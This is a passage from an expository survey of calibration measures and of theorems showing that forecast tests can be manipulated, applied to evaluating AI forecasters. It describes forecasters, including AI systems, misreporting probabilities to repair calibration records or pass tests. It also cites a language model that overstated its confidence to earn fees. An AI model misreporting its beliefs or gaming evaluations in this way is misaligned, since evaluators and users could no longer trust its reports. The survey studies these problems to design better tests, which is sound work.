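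The new measure removes the reward for misreporting but barely penalizes it. In the example with probabilities between 1/3 and 2/3, 100 honest forecasts have an expected error of about 0.0024, compared with about 0.0025 for 100 forecasts of 0.5. Chance variation in a single batch would be much larger than that difference. A forecaster who always says 0.5 here is very nearly calibrated, so its low error isn't a flaw in the measure. But a good result can't show that the forecaster reported all it knew.

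The proof also holds only if the outcomes are independent. In the earlier batch of 100 questions, every outcome depends on whether a recession starts, and each has a true chance of 50%. Honest reports have an expected two-bin error of 0.25. A forecaster who reports 20% on fifty arbitrarily chosen questions and 80% on the other fifty lowers it to about 0.20. The random cut-off puts the two halves in separate bins 60% of the time, which splits a single large shared error into two parts and makes the sum of squares smaller.

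When a question has several possible answers, a forecaster can also improve its score by misreporting which one it thinks is most likely. Testers often check calibration only for the answer to which the forecaster gives the highest probability. Suppose the forecaster believes that A has a 50% chance of being correct and B has 30%. If it names A, the noise term is 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. If it pretends that B is the most likely answer and gives it 30%, the noise term is only 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.21, so it gains by naming an answer it thinks is worse. Lu and colleagues fix this by adding a small penalty for wrong answers. For an answer whose true probability is q, the expected total becomes proportional to q(1 − q) + (1 − q) = 1 − q², which is lowest for the most likely answer.

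### Approximate truthfulness in a sequence

If the tester reveals each outcome before asking the next question, the averaged two-bin error is no longer truthful. In the example with 54 ones, the same eight false reports reduce it to zero. For sequences, Haghtalab and colleagues had already introduced a weaker standard in 2024. A measure is (α, β)-truthful if, for every process,

honest forecaster's expected error ≤ α × (lowest expected error of any strategy) + β.

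Exact truthfulness means α = 1 and β = 0. ECE falls far short of this standard. In the 300-outcome example, the lowest achievable error is zero but the honest forecaster's error is above zero, so no value of α is large enough when β = 0.

Their own measure, the *subsampled smooth calibration error*, satisfies the standard with β = 0 and an α that is the same for every process and length. The tester tosses a coin for each day to decide whether to include it, computes the smooth calibration error on the included days, and averages the result over all possible subsets. Subsampling makes repairs much less effective, because a repair works only if the days with bad luck and the days with false reports are both included.

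In the 300-outcome example, an honest forecaster has an expected total error of about 2.8 under this measure. One that misreports to repair its record still has an expected error of about 2.1, because a random half of a perfectly balanced record is usually a little unbalanced. Misreporting lowers the error by about a quarter, compared with lowering it to zero under ECE, so a forecaster that cares about small differences still has a reason to lie.

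### Forecasts that people act on

A tester may want a low calibration error to guarantee something to people who use the forecasts. An existing measure, U-calibration, does this. Among all the people who could take the forecasts at face value, whatever they stand to gain or lose, it measures how much worse off the worst-affected person was than if the forecaster had repeated the best single number every day. Qiao and Zhao (2025), in *Truthfulness of Decision-Theoretic Calibration Measures*, call a measure decision-theoretic if it is always at least some fixed fraction of U-calibration, so that a low value means nobody lost much compared with that constant forecast.

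They prove that no decision-theoretic measure can be both complete and truthful, even approximately. Their proof uses a process that starts with a 50% chance of rain and keeps the chance within a range, say between 49% and 51%. After a rainy day the chance moves halfway towards the top of the remaining range, and after a dry day it moves halfway towards the bottom. If the first day is rainy, the next chance is 50.5%. If that day is dry, the one after is 50.25%. The chances close in on some final value, and it rained on every day with a chance below that value and stayed dry on every day with a chance above it. Someone who carries an umbrella exactly when the forecast exceeds that value will therefore be wrong every day, even though every forecast gave the true chance of rain. If the forecaster had said 50% throughout, the same person would have been wrong on only about half the days. A decision-theoretic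 measure must therefore score the honest forecasts very badly.

This process needs chances of unlimited precision, but Qiao and Zhao found another example that doesn't. Suppose the chance of rain is 20% on each day in the first half of the series and 80% on each day in the second. An honest forecaster has a total U-calibration error of order √T, because the observed frequencies of rain will differ slightly from 20% and 80%, and someone's threshold for acting will fall between the forecast and the frequency. A forecaster who says 40% and 60% instead has an exponentially small expected error. But someone who carries an umbrella whenever the forecast exceeds 30% will then carry one on all the days when the true chance was 20%. U-calibration error doesn't include this harm, because it compares the umbrella carrier only with someone who acts on the same number every day.

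Qiao and Zhao's alternative, *step calibration*, adds up the errors of all forecasts at or below each threshold and uses the total furthest from zero as the score. Stating 40% instead of 20% then produces an error that grows in proportion to T, the number of days. If the tester also counts only a random half of the days, the measure is truthful up to a constant factor when outcomes are independent. For other processes, it is truthful up to modest factors if a little random noise is added to each day's chance, because the noise disrupts the process that closes in on a final value.

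### Why no sequential measure is exactly truthful

Hartline and colleagues had left open whether a sequential measure could be exactly truthful. In August 2026, Gokul and colleagues proved that none can be exactly truthful, complete and sound all at once, even if the outcomes are independent.

The proof is simplest for a measure that ignores the order of the forecasts. Let the first n outcomes be fair coin tosses and the next n always be 1. With probability 1/2ⁿ, every toss comes up 0. The honest forecaster then has n forecasts of 50% that were all followed by 0, and n forecasts of 100% that were all followed by 1, so its 50% forecasts look badly miscalibrated. A strategic forecaster reports honestly unless every toss comes up 0, in which case it keeps forecasting 50% in the second half. It then has 2n forecasts of 50%, half of them followed by 1, which is perfect calibration. If n is large,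 a complete and sound measure must give this record a lower error than the honest one. The two forecasters have identical records on every other history, so the strategic one has a lower expected error.

Gokul and colleagues show that a tester can't avoid this problem by using a measure that depends on the order of the forecasts, such as one that gives more weight to later ones. They use a *hybrid argument*, which turns one kind of record into another by changing a single entry at a time.

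1. Start with a record in which every forecast is 50% and a fair coin decides each outcome. These forecasts are calibrated.
2. Make a miscalibrated version by changing the forecast to 100% wherever the outcome is 1. The remaining forecasts of 50% are now always followed by 0.
3. Get from the calibrated version to the miscalibrated one by applying this change to day 1, then to days 1 and 2, and so on up to day T. If T is large, a complete and sound measure gives the final version a higher expected error than the original. The expected error must therefore rise at one of the steps, say on day m.
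4. That step alters nothing except the forecast on day m, and only if the outcome that day is 1. So there is at least one history of the first m − 1 days after which a forecast of 50% on day m has a lower expected error than 100%, even though the outcome is 1.
5. Build a process around that history. On each earlier day, the true chance is whatever the forecast was in that history, either 50% or 100%. On day m the outcome is certain to be 1, and every later day is a fair coin toss.

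An honest forecaster facing this process has a positive probability of seeing exactly the history from step 4. Its honest forecast is then 100%, but reporting 50% gives a lower expected error, so a forecaster that lies only at that point does better than one that is always honest. The argument doesn't use the measure's formula, so no choice of weighting can avoid the problem.

According to Gokul and colleagues, Pahan Dewasurendra independently proved related impossibility results in two 2026 manuscripts. Those results assume the measure is truthful even when outcomes may depend on one another. This is a stronger requirement, so the results rule out fewer measures.

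Gokul and colleagues also show that a measure could detect little misreporting if it had to be exactly truthful even when outcomes are dependent. If the true chance is 60% every day, a forecaster who always says 40% has an expected error at most 2.25 times that of an honest forecaster under any such measure, however many days the test lasts. The dishonest forecaster's error therefore shrinks to zero if the honest forecaster's does.

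### How much a liar can gain

The theorem doesn't say that the gain from lying is large. In the hybrid argument, the forecaster has to wait for one particular history, which may be extremely rare. When the coin is fair, the proof guarantees a gain of at least

(2^(2−T) / T) × D,

where D is the difference in expected error between the miscalibrated and the calibrated record. For 100 days, that is D multiplied by about 3 × 10⁻³². For ECE, the real gain is vastly greater, as the 300-outcome example shows. The formula is only a floor that applies to every complete and sound measure.

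Gokul and colleagues then construct a measure that comes close to the floor. They subtract a tolerance from the smooth calibration error and count any negative result as zero. Luck alone almost never pushes an honest forecaster past the tolerance, so there is almost no error for the forecaster to reduce by misreporting. They also add the average squared error with a small weight, which penalizes false reports even within the tolerance. The tolerance and the weight can both be set at 1/T^(1/4), for instance. They shrink as the series grows, which keeps the measure complete and sound.

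For T = 300, the tolerance is 0.24. The honest forecaster with 54 ones is well within it, and the eight false reports that used to help now add 0.0016 through the squared error. In tests this short, the measure gives a near-perfect incentive to be honest but detects misreporting poorly. A forecaster who overstates every chance by 20 percentage points still falls within the tolerance and is penalized only about 0.01, through the squared error. Over a million days, the tolerance falls to about 0.03. If that is long enough for the paper's bound to apply, no strategy can beat the truth by more than about 10⁻¹⁴ on the part of the measure without the squared error.

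### Asking in a batch or in sequence

To remove an AI system's incentive to misreport, an evaluator should, where possible, ask all the questions before revealing any outcome. The system then can't adjust later forecasts to offset earlier errors, and an exactly truthful measure is possible if the outcomes are independent. When questions have to come in sequence, such as daily forecasts that draw on the previous day's news, the evaluator can use a subsampled measure, though a small incentive to misreport remains.

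A truthful calibration measure encourages honest reporting only if the forecaster is trying to minimize its error. The language model in Arghal and colleagues' experiment overstated its confidence because it earned fees when users delegated tasks to it, and a better calibration measure would not have removed that incentive.

Low calibration error is therefore weak evidence of honest reports. A system can achieve it by misreporting later forecasts to offset earlier errors, or by announcing the average of the odds for every event when it knows the odds of each. In *Calibeating*, Foster and Hart (2022) recommend testing forecasters by their average squared error instead. An evaluator who has to ask questions in sequence can also include some whose answers the system is certain to know. A strategic system can use these to repair its calibration record, but a 50% forecast on one of them is easy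 to spot.

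## Finite tests that seldom fail the truth

The calibration test is not the only test that forecasters can defeat. Sandroni proved in 2003 that if a prequential test ends after a fixed number of days and passes the truth with probability 1 − ε, some randomized way of forecasting passes it with the same probability on every sequence of outcomes. For example, if an honest expert is guaranteed a 95% chance of passing, someone who knows nothing can get the same chance by forecasting this way.

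In *A Nonmanipulable Test*, Olszewski and Sandroni extended this beyond prequential tests to tests that read the forecaster's whole theory, including its forecasts for histories that never occur, as long as every pass comes after finitely many days. In their version, the uninformed forecaster's guarantee falls short of the expert's, but the forecaster can make the gap as small as it likes.

The 95% is the expert's chance of passing under the least favorable process. Experts might pass a test 99.9% of the time under most processes, but the uninformed forecaster would still be guaranteed only a 95% chance of passing.

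### The proof as a game

Suppose the test lasts n days. Nature chooses a sequence of outcomes and the forecaster chooses a theory, and both may choose at random. The forecaster wins if its theory passes, and nature wins if it fails.

1. Fix any random choice by nature. It is a probability law over sequences of outcomes, which is exactly what a process is.
2. A forecaster who knew this law could announce it as its theory. The test passes the truth, so the forecaster would win with probability at least 1 − ε. It therefore has a good reply to every strategy that nature could use.
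3. By the minimax theorem, the forecaster also has a single lottery over theories that wins with probability at least 1 − ε against all of nature's strategies.
4. Those strategies include picking one fixed sequence of outcomes. The lottery therefore passes with probability at least 1 − ε on every sequence, so the test is manipulable.

Hart's 1995 proof for the calibration test has the same structure, but it needed bounds on calibration scores. Here the only fact about the test that matters is that it passes the truth, so the property that protects honest experts is also what lets the uninformed forecaster through. (Von Neumann's minimax theorem requires a finite number of choices on each side, and there are infinitely many theories, so Sandroni used a later version by Ky Fan.)

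A two-day test illustrates the lottery. The tester fails a theory if the history that occurs is the one to which the theory gave the lowest probability, with a fixed rule for ties. There are four possible histories, so the least likely has a probability of at most 25%, and an honest expert passes at least 75% of the time. An uninformed forecaster can pick one of the four at random and announce a theory that rules it out. The forecaster fails only if that history occurs, so it also passes 75% of the time. For a ten-day test, both figures rise to 1,023/1,024.

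### Likelihood tests

The same lottery defeats the likelihood test in Pomatto's example, even if the benchmark theory Q isn't a fair coin. A forecaster that rules out history h divides Q's probability for every other history by 1 − Q(h). Suppose Q gives rain a 70% chance on each of two days.

| History | Benchmark Q | Theory that rules out two rainy days | Theory that rules out two dry days |
|---|---|---|---|
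| Rain, rain | 49% | 0% | 53.8% |
| Rain, dry | 21% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
| Dry, rain | 21% | 41.2% | 23.1% |
| Dry, dry | 9% | 17.6% | 0% |

Each theory beats the benchmark on every history except the one it rules out. The forecaster chooses which history to rule out uniformly at random, however uneven the benchmark is, so the forecaster fails with probability at most 2⁻ⁿ.

Sandroni's theorem doesn't cover this test, because the test fails an honest forecaster when the true process is the benchmark. The tester could fix that by failing the forecaster only if the benchmark gave the observed history at least 20 times the probability that the forecaster's theory did. An honest expert would then fail at most 5% of the time, but an uninformed forecaster could announce the benchmark as its theory and never fail.

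To prevent this, the tester can make the alternative depend on the theory. *Manipulability of Future-Independent Tests* (Olszewski and Sandroni, 2008) describes a test whose alternative adds a fixed amount to every forecast of 50% or less and subtracts it from every higher forecast. The forecaster passes if the alternative's likelihood becomes negligible compared with the theory's. An honest expert passes in the long run because the alternative is wrong by the same amount every day.

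Suppose the fixed amount is 10 percentage points. An uninformed forecaster can toss a fair coin each day to choose between stating 50% and 51%. The table shows how each day's outcome changes the alternative's likelihood relative to the theory's.

| Stated chance | Alternative | If it rains | If it stays dry |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 60% | multiplied by 1.20 | multiplied by 0.80 |
| 51% | 41% | multiplied by 0.80 | multiplied by 1.20 |

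Each day, whatever the weather, the ratio is equally likely to rise or fall by about a fifth. One rise and one fall multiply it by about 0.96, so it tends to shrink over time. After 1,000 days, the alternative is typically more than 60 million times less likely than the theory, and the chance that it is more likely than the theory is below 1%. The forecaster can toss all 1,000 coins before the first day, so this is a lottery over complete theories.

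A forecaster can pass some tests without a lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni also consider a test that compares the average forecast with the overall frequency of rain. The forecaster says 50% on the first day, then predicts with certainty that each day's weather will be the same as the day before. The sum of its forecasts always differs from the number of rainy days by exactly one half. After 100 days, its average forecast is within half a percentage point of the frequency, even though it was wrong every time the weather changed.

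### Testing by betting

The minimax proof doesn't give the forecaster a way to find the lottery. *Good randomized sequential probability forecasting is always possible* (Vovk and Shafer, 2005) gives a version that works one day at a time. It replaces the test with a sceptic who starts with $1 and may bet each day on rain or against it, at the odds implied by the forecast, as long as he can cover his losses. He refutes the forecasts if he becomes rich. When the forecasts are the true chances, his bets gain nothing on average, so he has at most a 5% chance of ever turning $1 into $20.

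Each day the sceptic has to announce how he would bet at every possible forecast. Suppose he will bet on rain if the forecast is below 50% and against it otherwise, winning or losing $1 times the gap between forecast and outcome. The forecaster tosses a fair coin to choose between forecasts of 49.9% and 50%. If it rains, the sceptic either gains 50.1 cents or loses 50 cents. If it stays dry, he either loses 49.9 cents or gains 50 cents. Either way, his average gain is a twentieth of a cent. By choosing between closer and closer forecasts each day, the forecaster can keep the sum of these average gains below any positive amount it chooses, forever.

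Vovk and Shafer treat the forecaster's random number generator as a player, and the forecaster bets on its draws. They show that the forecaster can make its winnings from these bets match the sceptic's as closely as it likes. The sceptic can therefore get rich only if the generator's draws don't look random.

A finite test can be turned into such a bet, which gives another proof of a simplified form of Sandroni's theorem. In outline, the proof tracks the *risk*, which is the highest chance of failing that an honest forecaster could still face, given the record so far. The risk starts at no more than ε and ends at 1 if the forecaster fails or 0 if it passes. If the forecaster knew today's chance of rain and stated it, the risk would not rise on average. By the minimax theorem, even without knowing that chance, the forecaster can choose today's forecast by a lottery that keeps the risk from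 rising on average, whether or not it rains, apart from a small rounding error. The average risk at the end, which equals the probability of failing, is therefore at most about ε.

The betting version is more general than Sandroni's. It needs no end date, doesn't assume that a probability law generates the outcomes, and lets the sceptic change his approach midway in response to the record or outside news. A tester therefore gains nothing by inventing new checks along the way, as long as the forecaster learns of each check before making the forecast it applies to.

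If the sceptic's bet changes continuously with the forecast, the forecaster doesn't need to randomize. It looks for a forecast at which the sceptic would bet nothing. If there isn't one, the sceptic bets the same way at every forecast, so the forecaster says 100% if the bets are on rain and 0% if they are against it. The sceptic then never gains anything. In *Defensive Forecasting*, Vovk uses this to turn laws of probability into forecasting algorithms. Given a law expressed as a continuous betting strategy, the algorithm produces forecasts that obey the law on any data. *Continuous and randomized defensive forecasting* (2007) covers both the continuous and the randomized versions, for outcomes more general than rain or no rain.

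Vovk and Shafer conclude that if good-looking probabilities exist for any sequence, the claim that some completely unknown probability law governs the sequence has very little content. A tester who promises to pass the truth, whatever it may be, is testing something close to that claim. By contrast, the data can refute a forecaster who commits in advance to one fully specified law.

### Tests with no fixed end

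Olszewski and Sandroni study tests that can fail the forecaster on any day, with no deadline. They require only that a failure on a given day depend on the outcomes so far and on forecasts up to that day. They show that an uninformed forecaster can manipulate any such test that passes the truth, with an arbitrarily small loss in probability. The proof is harder because the game never ends. They restrict the forecaster to a finite list of permitted values each day, which makes the minimax theorem applicable, and then show that well-chosen lists hardly reduce its chance of passing.

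A heavier penalty for failing doesn't help either. Suppose honest experts fail at most 4% of the time, and the tester pays the forecaster a fee worth 1 in advance but imposes a penalty worth 20 if it ever fails. An expert expects to lose at most 0.8 to the penalty, which is less than the fee, so it accepts. An uninformed forecaster who judges the offer by its worst case also expects to lose about 0.8, so it accepts too. With a penalty of 30, the expected loss for either of them could reach 1.2, which is more than the fee.

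Shmaya (2008), in *Many inspections are manipulable*, dropped the requirement that a failure show up on some particular day, so his tester sees the entire infinite record before giving a verdict. The result covers all prequential tests that are Borel, meaning that the set of passing records can be built from conditions on finitely many days by countable combinations and complements. It also holds if the forecaster gives probabilities for the next several days each time. The proof treats the test as an infinite game between forecaster and nature and relies on a theorem by Donald Martin, which shows that such games have a value but doesn't produce the winning strategy.

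Shmaya also found two exceptions. First, he used the axiom of choice to prove that some non-Borel prequential tests can't be manipulated. In the second exception, the tester asks each day for the probability that it will rain on infinitely many days in total. The forecaster passes if its answers approach 100% when it does rain infinitely often and 0% when it doesn't. An expert who knows the process passes with certainty, but no uninformed strategy guarantees a pass with a probability above 50%. However, nobody can ever observe whether it rains infinitely often.

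Some non-manipulable tests use forecasts for days still to come, but even these take an unpredictable time to catch anyone. In *Strategic Manipulation of Empirical Tests*, Olszewski and Sandroni prove that under any test that passes the truth, an uninformed forecaster can avoid failing for as many days as it chooses in advance. If it chooses 1,000 days, for example, we can stop the test on day 1,000 and pass everybody who has not yet failed. This shortened test is finite and still passes the truth, so some lottery defeats it.

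The forecaster has no guarantee after day 1,000, and it can't get one by planning for longer tests. As the planned length grows, the lotteries approach a limiting lottery, but if the full test is non-manipulable, that lottery doesn't reliably delay failure on every sequence. The forecaster therefore benefits from knowing roughly how many questions the tester will ask. An evaluator could keep that number secret, but the forecaster can plan for far more questions than any evaluator is likely to ask.

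Even unlimited data would not always expose the forecaster. Olszewski and Sandroni show that for any finite list of processes, the forecaster has a lottery that is about as likely to pass as an honest expert, except on sequences that are very improbable under every process on the list. So if the forecaster knows which few processes a tester has in mind, she should expect it to pass even a non-manipulable test.

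### Secret tests

The forecaster's lottery depends on the test, so the tester might choose her test at random and keep the choice secret. Olszewski and Sandroni prove two results about this strategy, Propositions 3 and 4, which seem to contradict each other.

A ten-day example shows the apparent conflict. The tester picks one of the 1,024 possible histories at random and writes it down. She fails the forecaster if that history occurs and the forecaster's theory gave it a probability of 5% or less. Whatever she writes down, an honest expert fails at most 5% of the time. An uninformed forecaster says 50% every day, so its theory gives each history a probability of 1/1,024.

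- Whatever the tester has written down, there is a history on which the forecaster is certain to fail.
- Whatever history occurs, the chance that the tester wrote it down is only 1/1,024.

Both statements are true. The forecaster seems certain to fail in one because nature chooses the weather after seeing the tester's note, while in the other nature chooses without seeing it.

Proposition 3 concerns a version of this test with infinitely many days. The tester draws an infinite sequence of weather at random and builds a benchmark theory that spreads its probability over all the sequences that match the drawn one from some day onwards. The forecaster fails if the benchmark's likelihood grows without limit relative to its own. However the forecaster randomizes, the tester will almost surely draw a test that has a topologically large set of sequences on which it is certain to fail. (A set can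 be large in this sense and still be very improbable.)

Proposition 4 covers all randomly chosen prequential tests that pass the truth with probability 1, including that one. For any such test, the forecaster has a lottery that passes with probability close to 1 on every sequence, where the probability takes account of both the forecaster's draw and the tester's. If T is 1 for a pass and 0 for a failure, the two results for the infinite test are:

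- Proposition 3: the average over tests of [the lowest pass rate on any sequence] = 0, for every lottery;
- Proposition 4: the lowest value on any sequence of [the average of T over tests and theories] ≥ 1 − δ, for some lottery.

Olszewski and Sandroni regard Proposition 4 as the natural extension of the earlier theorems. The forecaster knows the odds of both draws, and the weather is the only thing it doesn't know, so its worst case is the worst sequence of weather. This is usually the relevant case for an evaluator of AI systems, because events in the world don't depend on which test she has chosen. That would change if someone saw the test and then picked questions to make the system fail.

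### What the forecaster has to know

Keeping the choice of test secret can help if the forecaster also doesn't know the odds with which the tester chooses. Olszewski and Sandroni give an example with two days, four possible histories and one test for each history. Each test passes everybody unless its history occurs, in which case it passes only theories that gave that history a probability of at least 5/8. An honest expert passes each test with a probability of at least 3/8.

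No theory can assign probability 5/8 to two different histories. So whatever lottery the forecaster uses, at least one history gets 5/8 with a probability of 1/4 or less. If the tester can predict the lottery, she picks the test for that history, and the forecaster's worst-case chance of passing falls to at most 1/4. But if the forecaster can predict the test, it can guarantee itself a chance of about 3/8. Whoever anticipates the other does better, so the game has no equilibrium when both choose at the same time.

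The gap gets much wider in longer tests. Over ten days there are 1,024 possible histories. The tester can choose one and fail a theory only if that history occurs and the theory gave it a probability of one half or less. Honest experts still pass at least half the time. For any uninformed lottery over theories, there is some history that has at most a 1/1,024 chance of being given a probability above one half. If the tester has chosen that history and it occurs, the forecaster is almost certain to fail. Olszewski and Sandroni prove more generally that no single lottery guarantees any chance of passing whichever test the tester picks from those the theorem says are individually manipulable.

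This is less useful than it sounds to a tester who can choose the test but can't influence the outcomes, because the history on which the forecaster would fail may well never occur.

### Precision and computation

The forecaster may also need to state its probabilities very precisely. V'yugin (2008), in *A game-theoretic version of Oakes' example for randomized forecasting*, shows that Vovk and Shafer's result holds only if the precision of the forecasts increases without limit. If the forecaster must round to a fixed grid, every forecasting method fails some test.

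The betting example shows how this can happen. Suppose the forecaster may state only whole percentages and the true chance of rain is 49.5% every day. The sceptic bets on rain when he hears 49% and against it when he hears 50%, gaining half a cent a day on average in both cases. This is of little use to an evaluator, because an honest expert who has to round loses the same half cent, and even if the sceptic always stakes the fraction of his money that makes it grow fastest, he typically needs about 14,000 days to double it.

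Computation is a more serious obstacle. Sandroni and Shmaya (2013), in *A Prequential Test for Exchangeable Theories*, point out that the impossibility theorems show that a successful scheme exists, but not how to construct it in practice. A forecaster could work backwards from the last day of a test, as in the proof based on risk. But if forecasts are whole percentages and each day has two possible outcomes, a single day has 202 possible records and ten days have about 10²³. The forecaster can't examine them all unless the test has some structure that allows a shortcut.

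Many ordinary tests allow a shortcut. The forecaster can pass the calibration test by keeping track of its error at each stated value, and the likelihood test with the shifted alternative by tossing a coin. When the tester states her test as a betting strategy, the forecaster only has to solve one small problem a day. It might not even need to work out for itself how to pass. If a developer repeatedly trains an AI system on the same test's verdicts, the system might find at least part of a passing strategy by trial and error.

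## Tests that demand every conditional forecast

A tester can avoid these impossibility theorems by asking for more than daily forecasts and setting no deadline. The forecaster hands over its whole theory before the first day, including what it would forecast after histories that never occur. The tester may then reject the theory on any later day, but never finally accepts it. Asking for forecasts a fixed number of days ahead isn't enough, because the manipulation results of Olszewski and Sandroni and of Shmaya cover those too.

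### An existence proof

*Non-Bayesian Testing of a Stochastic Prediction* (Dekel and Feinberg, 2006) introduced the first test of this kind, which relies on a topological idea of size. A set of sequences is *nowhere dense* if every finite history has some finite continuation that rules out membership in the set. A *first-category* set is a countable union of nowhere dense sets. Such a set counts as topologically small, and its complement as topologically large.

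A topologically small set can still have high probability. The sequences in which it rains on 50% of days in the long run form a small set, but if a fair coin decides whether it rains each day, the resulting sequence is in that set with probability 1. Dekel and Feinberg prove that every theory gives probability 1 to some small set, and their basic test passes the theory only if the observed sequence is in that set. A wrong theory fails with probability 1 unless the true process is in a topologically small set of processes.

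No single theory manipulates the basic test, but a lottery over theories might. Dekel and Feinberg therefore add a *Lusin set*, an uncountable set of sequences that shares at most countably many members with any small set. On a sequence in the Lusin set, a theory passes only if it gave that exact infinite sequence a positive probability. This rule makes the true theory fail on at most countably many more sequences, each with probability zero, so it still passes with probability 1. A lottery over theories can give a positive average probability to only countably many individual sequences. On every other sequence in the Lusin set, a forecaster who uses the lottery is certain to fail.

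To show that Lusin sets exist, Dekel and Feinberg assume the continuum hypothesis, which says that no infinite set is larger than the set of whole numbers but smaller than the set of real numbers. The usual axioms of mathematics neither prove nor refute it. The proof also doesn't show which sequences belong to the set. Suppose a forecaster says that a fair coin toss decides whether it rains each day, and it then stays dry every third day and rains on all the others. Olszewski and Sandroni point out that no researcher could determine whether this theory had failed Dekel and Feinberg's test.

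### The global category test

Olszewski and Sandroni's *global category test* doesn't need the continuum hypothesis and has an explicit formula. For the fair-coin theory, with 1 for rain and 0 for a dry day, the tester builds it as follows.

1. List every sequence that ends in zeros forever. One possible order begins 000…, 1000…, 01000…, 11000…, 001000….
2. Choose a whole number k. Surround the i-th sequence on the list with the set of all sequences that share its first k + i outcomes. A fair coin lands in this set with probability 2^−(k+i).
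3. Add up these probabilities over the whole list. The total is 2^−(k+1) + 2^−(k+2) + … = 2^−k, so the sets together have a probability of at most 2^−k.
4. Repeat this for every k. The theory fails if, for every k, the actual sequence lies in at least one of the sets, and the sequence isn't itself on the list.

The table shows the first few sets for k = 5.

| Position on the list (i) | Listed sequence | Shared outcomes | Opening of every sequence in the set | Probability under a fair coin |
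|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 000… | 6 | 000000 | 1/64 |
| 2 | 1000… | 7 | 1000000 | 1/128 |
| 3 | 01000… | 8 | 01000000 | 1/256 |
| 4 | 11000… | 9 | 110000000 | 1/512 |
| 5 | 001000… | 10 | 0010000000 | 1/1,024 |

For any other theory P, the tester keeps the same list but changes the number of shared outcomes. Around the i-th sequence, she uses the smallest number t for which

P(sequences that share the first t outcomes, except the listed sequence itself) ≤ 2^−(k+i).

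She leaves out the listed sequence because a theory might give it a large probability, such as a 50% chance that it never rains, and then no value of t would be big enough.

The true process passes with probability 1. It fails only on sequences that lie in the sets for every k, and the probability of such a sequence is at most 2^−k for every k, so it is zero.

Each theory nevertheless fails on a topologically large set. If it stays dry forever after any finite history, the resulting sequence is on the list, so every history has continuations that enter the sets for any given k.

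Randomizing doesn't help the forecaster, because the sets for all theories surround the same listed sequences. Suppose the forecaster randomly picks either the fair-coin theory or one that gives rain a 10% chance every day. For k = 1, the set around the all-dry sequence contains every sequence that opens with 2 dry days under the fair-coin theory, and every sequence that opens with 14 under the other. Any sequence that opens with 14 dry days is therefore in both sets.

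A lottery over infinitely many theories may include some that need arbitrarily long matches. But for each listed sequence and each k, the tester can find a length that is enough for all but a tiny share of the lottery. Olszewski and Sandroni choose these shares to add up to at most 2^−m, for any m they like. The forecaster then fails with probability at least 1 − 2^−m on a topologically large set of sequences. The sequences that belong to this set for every m also form a topologically large set, and the forecaster is certain to fail on them.

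The minimax argument from the finite tests doesn't apply here. The forecaster still has a good reply to any process it knows, but the minimax theorem also requires a kind of continuity that this test lacks.

### Rejecting in finite time

A tester who can't wait forever can use a single value of k. She rejects the theory as soon as the weather has matched a listed sequence for the required number of days and then departed from it. With k = 5, an honest expert fails with probability at most 1/32, or about 3%. This version rejects a theory on every sequence where the original does, so it can't be manipulated either. Olszewski and Sandroni prove more generally that any test has a stricter version that rejects in finite time and raises the chance that an honest expert fails by an arbitrarily small amount.

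The finite version also shows how forecasts for histories that did not occur affect the verdict. Suppose two theories both give rain a 50% chance on day 1 and, if that day is dry, a 1% chance on day 2. If both days are dry, theory A predicts dry weather forever, while theory B gives rain a 50% chance every day after that. The first day turns out dry and the second rainy.

Both theories made the same forecasts for these two days, so a prequential test couldn't tell them apart. But under theory A, the chance of a dry first day followed by rain at any later time was 0.5 × 0.01 = 0.5%. That is below the limit of 1/64 for the all-dry sequence, so A fails this test. Under theory B, rain was certain to come eventually, so the corresponding chance was 50% and B survives for now.

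Olszewski and Sandroni also turn their test into a likelihood test, which compares the forecaster's theory with an alternative. The alternative is a mixture of versions of the forecaster's theory, each conditioned on a smaller rejection set than the last. If the actual sequence lies in all of these sets, the alternative's likelihood grows without limit relative to that of the forecaster's theory.

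### Weakness of the test

An uninformed forecaster isn't necessarily likely to fail a non-manipulable test, and Olszewski and Sandroni don't claim that a theory that passes must be close to the true process. The fair-coin theory can be far from the truth and still pass. With the list above, it fails the original test only if dry spells keep getting exponentially longer. After rain on day 20, for example, a dry spell must last beyond day 524,288 to count against the theory. One sequence on which it fails has rain on days 1, 4, 13 and 4,110, and then not again for more than 10^1,236 days.

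The fair-coin theory passes if it stays dry every third day and rains on all the others. It also passes with probability 1 under any process in which the chance of rain never falls below 1%, even if the true chance is 90% every day. The tester can catch such errors by adding another test, such as a calibration test. Because the global category test passes the truth with probability 1, combining it with any other test adds no risk for an honest expert, and the combination is still not manipulable. Olszewski and Sandroni still do not recommend the global category test, because it may have undesirable properties that nobody has studied.

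Dekel and Feinberg's test has a similar weakness. When a process gives each individual infinite sequence zero probability, as repeated tosses of a fair coin do, the sequences on which an uninformed forecaster is certain to fail have a total probability of zero. Dekel and Feinberg worried that their result might be too strong, because it appears to let a tester assess a theory from a single observation, one infinite sequence.

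The practical case for a non-manipulable test therefore depends on a very pessimistic forecaster. Under the earlier contract, with a fee worth 1 and a penalty worth 20, an honest expert facing the k = 5 version expects to lose at most 20/32, or about 0.63, so it still accepts. An uninformed forecaster who judges by the worst case expects to lose 20, so it declines. But one who thinks the worst sequences are very unlikely may accept, as Olszewski and Sandroni acknowledge. The offer would probably not deter an AI system trained to do well on average, since such training gives it little reason to focus on the worst case.

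### Asking a frozen model

Few human experts could supply a complete theory. Dekel and Feinberg note that their test doesn't work on someone who can judge each day's weather when it comes but has no theory of it in advance. An AI model might be easier to test this way. AI systems don't appear in the theorems, so applying the theorems to them is an inference.

A model with frozen weights, a fixed prompt and a fixed random seed gives one answer to each history. Together, those answers amount to a theory, even if nobody writes it out. The tester can copy the model, reset it after each question and ask about histories she has invented. If she keeps a frozen copy, she can wait for the real outcomes and then ask only the questions her test requires, instead of collecting all the answers in advance.

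The seed matters because language models often give different answers to the same question on different runs, as Paleka, Sudhir and colleagues (2024) note in *Consistency Checks for Language Model Forecasters*. Without a fixed seed, the tester might be examining a different theory from the one that produced the real forecasts. A model that searches the web or remembers earlier conversations isn't a fixed theory either, unless the tester freezes those inputs too.

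In *Outcome Indistinguishability*, Dwork, Kim and colleagues (2020) give a separate reason to let testers query a model. In their example, a medical board audits a program that predicts patients' chances of survival. The board might see only the patients and their outcomes, see the program's predictions for those patients as well, or be able to ask about any patient it can describe. With the same computing power, a board that can ask about any patient can run much stronger tests than one that sees only past predictions. It can use the program's answers on easier cases to check harder ones. However, Dwork and colleagues also show that an incorrect model can pass every efficient test of this kind.

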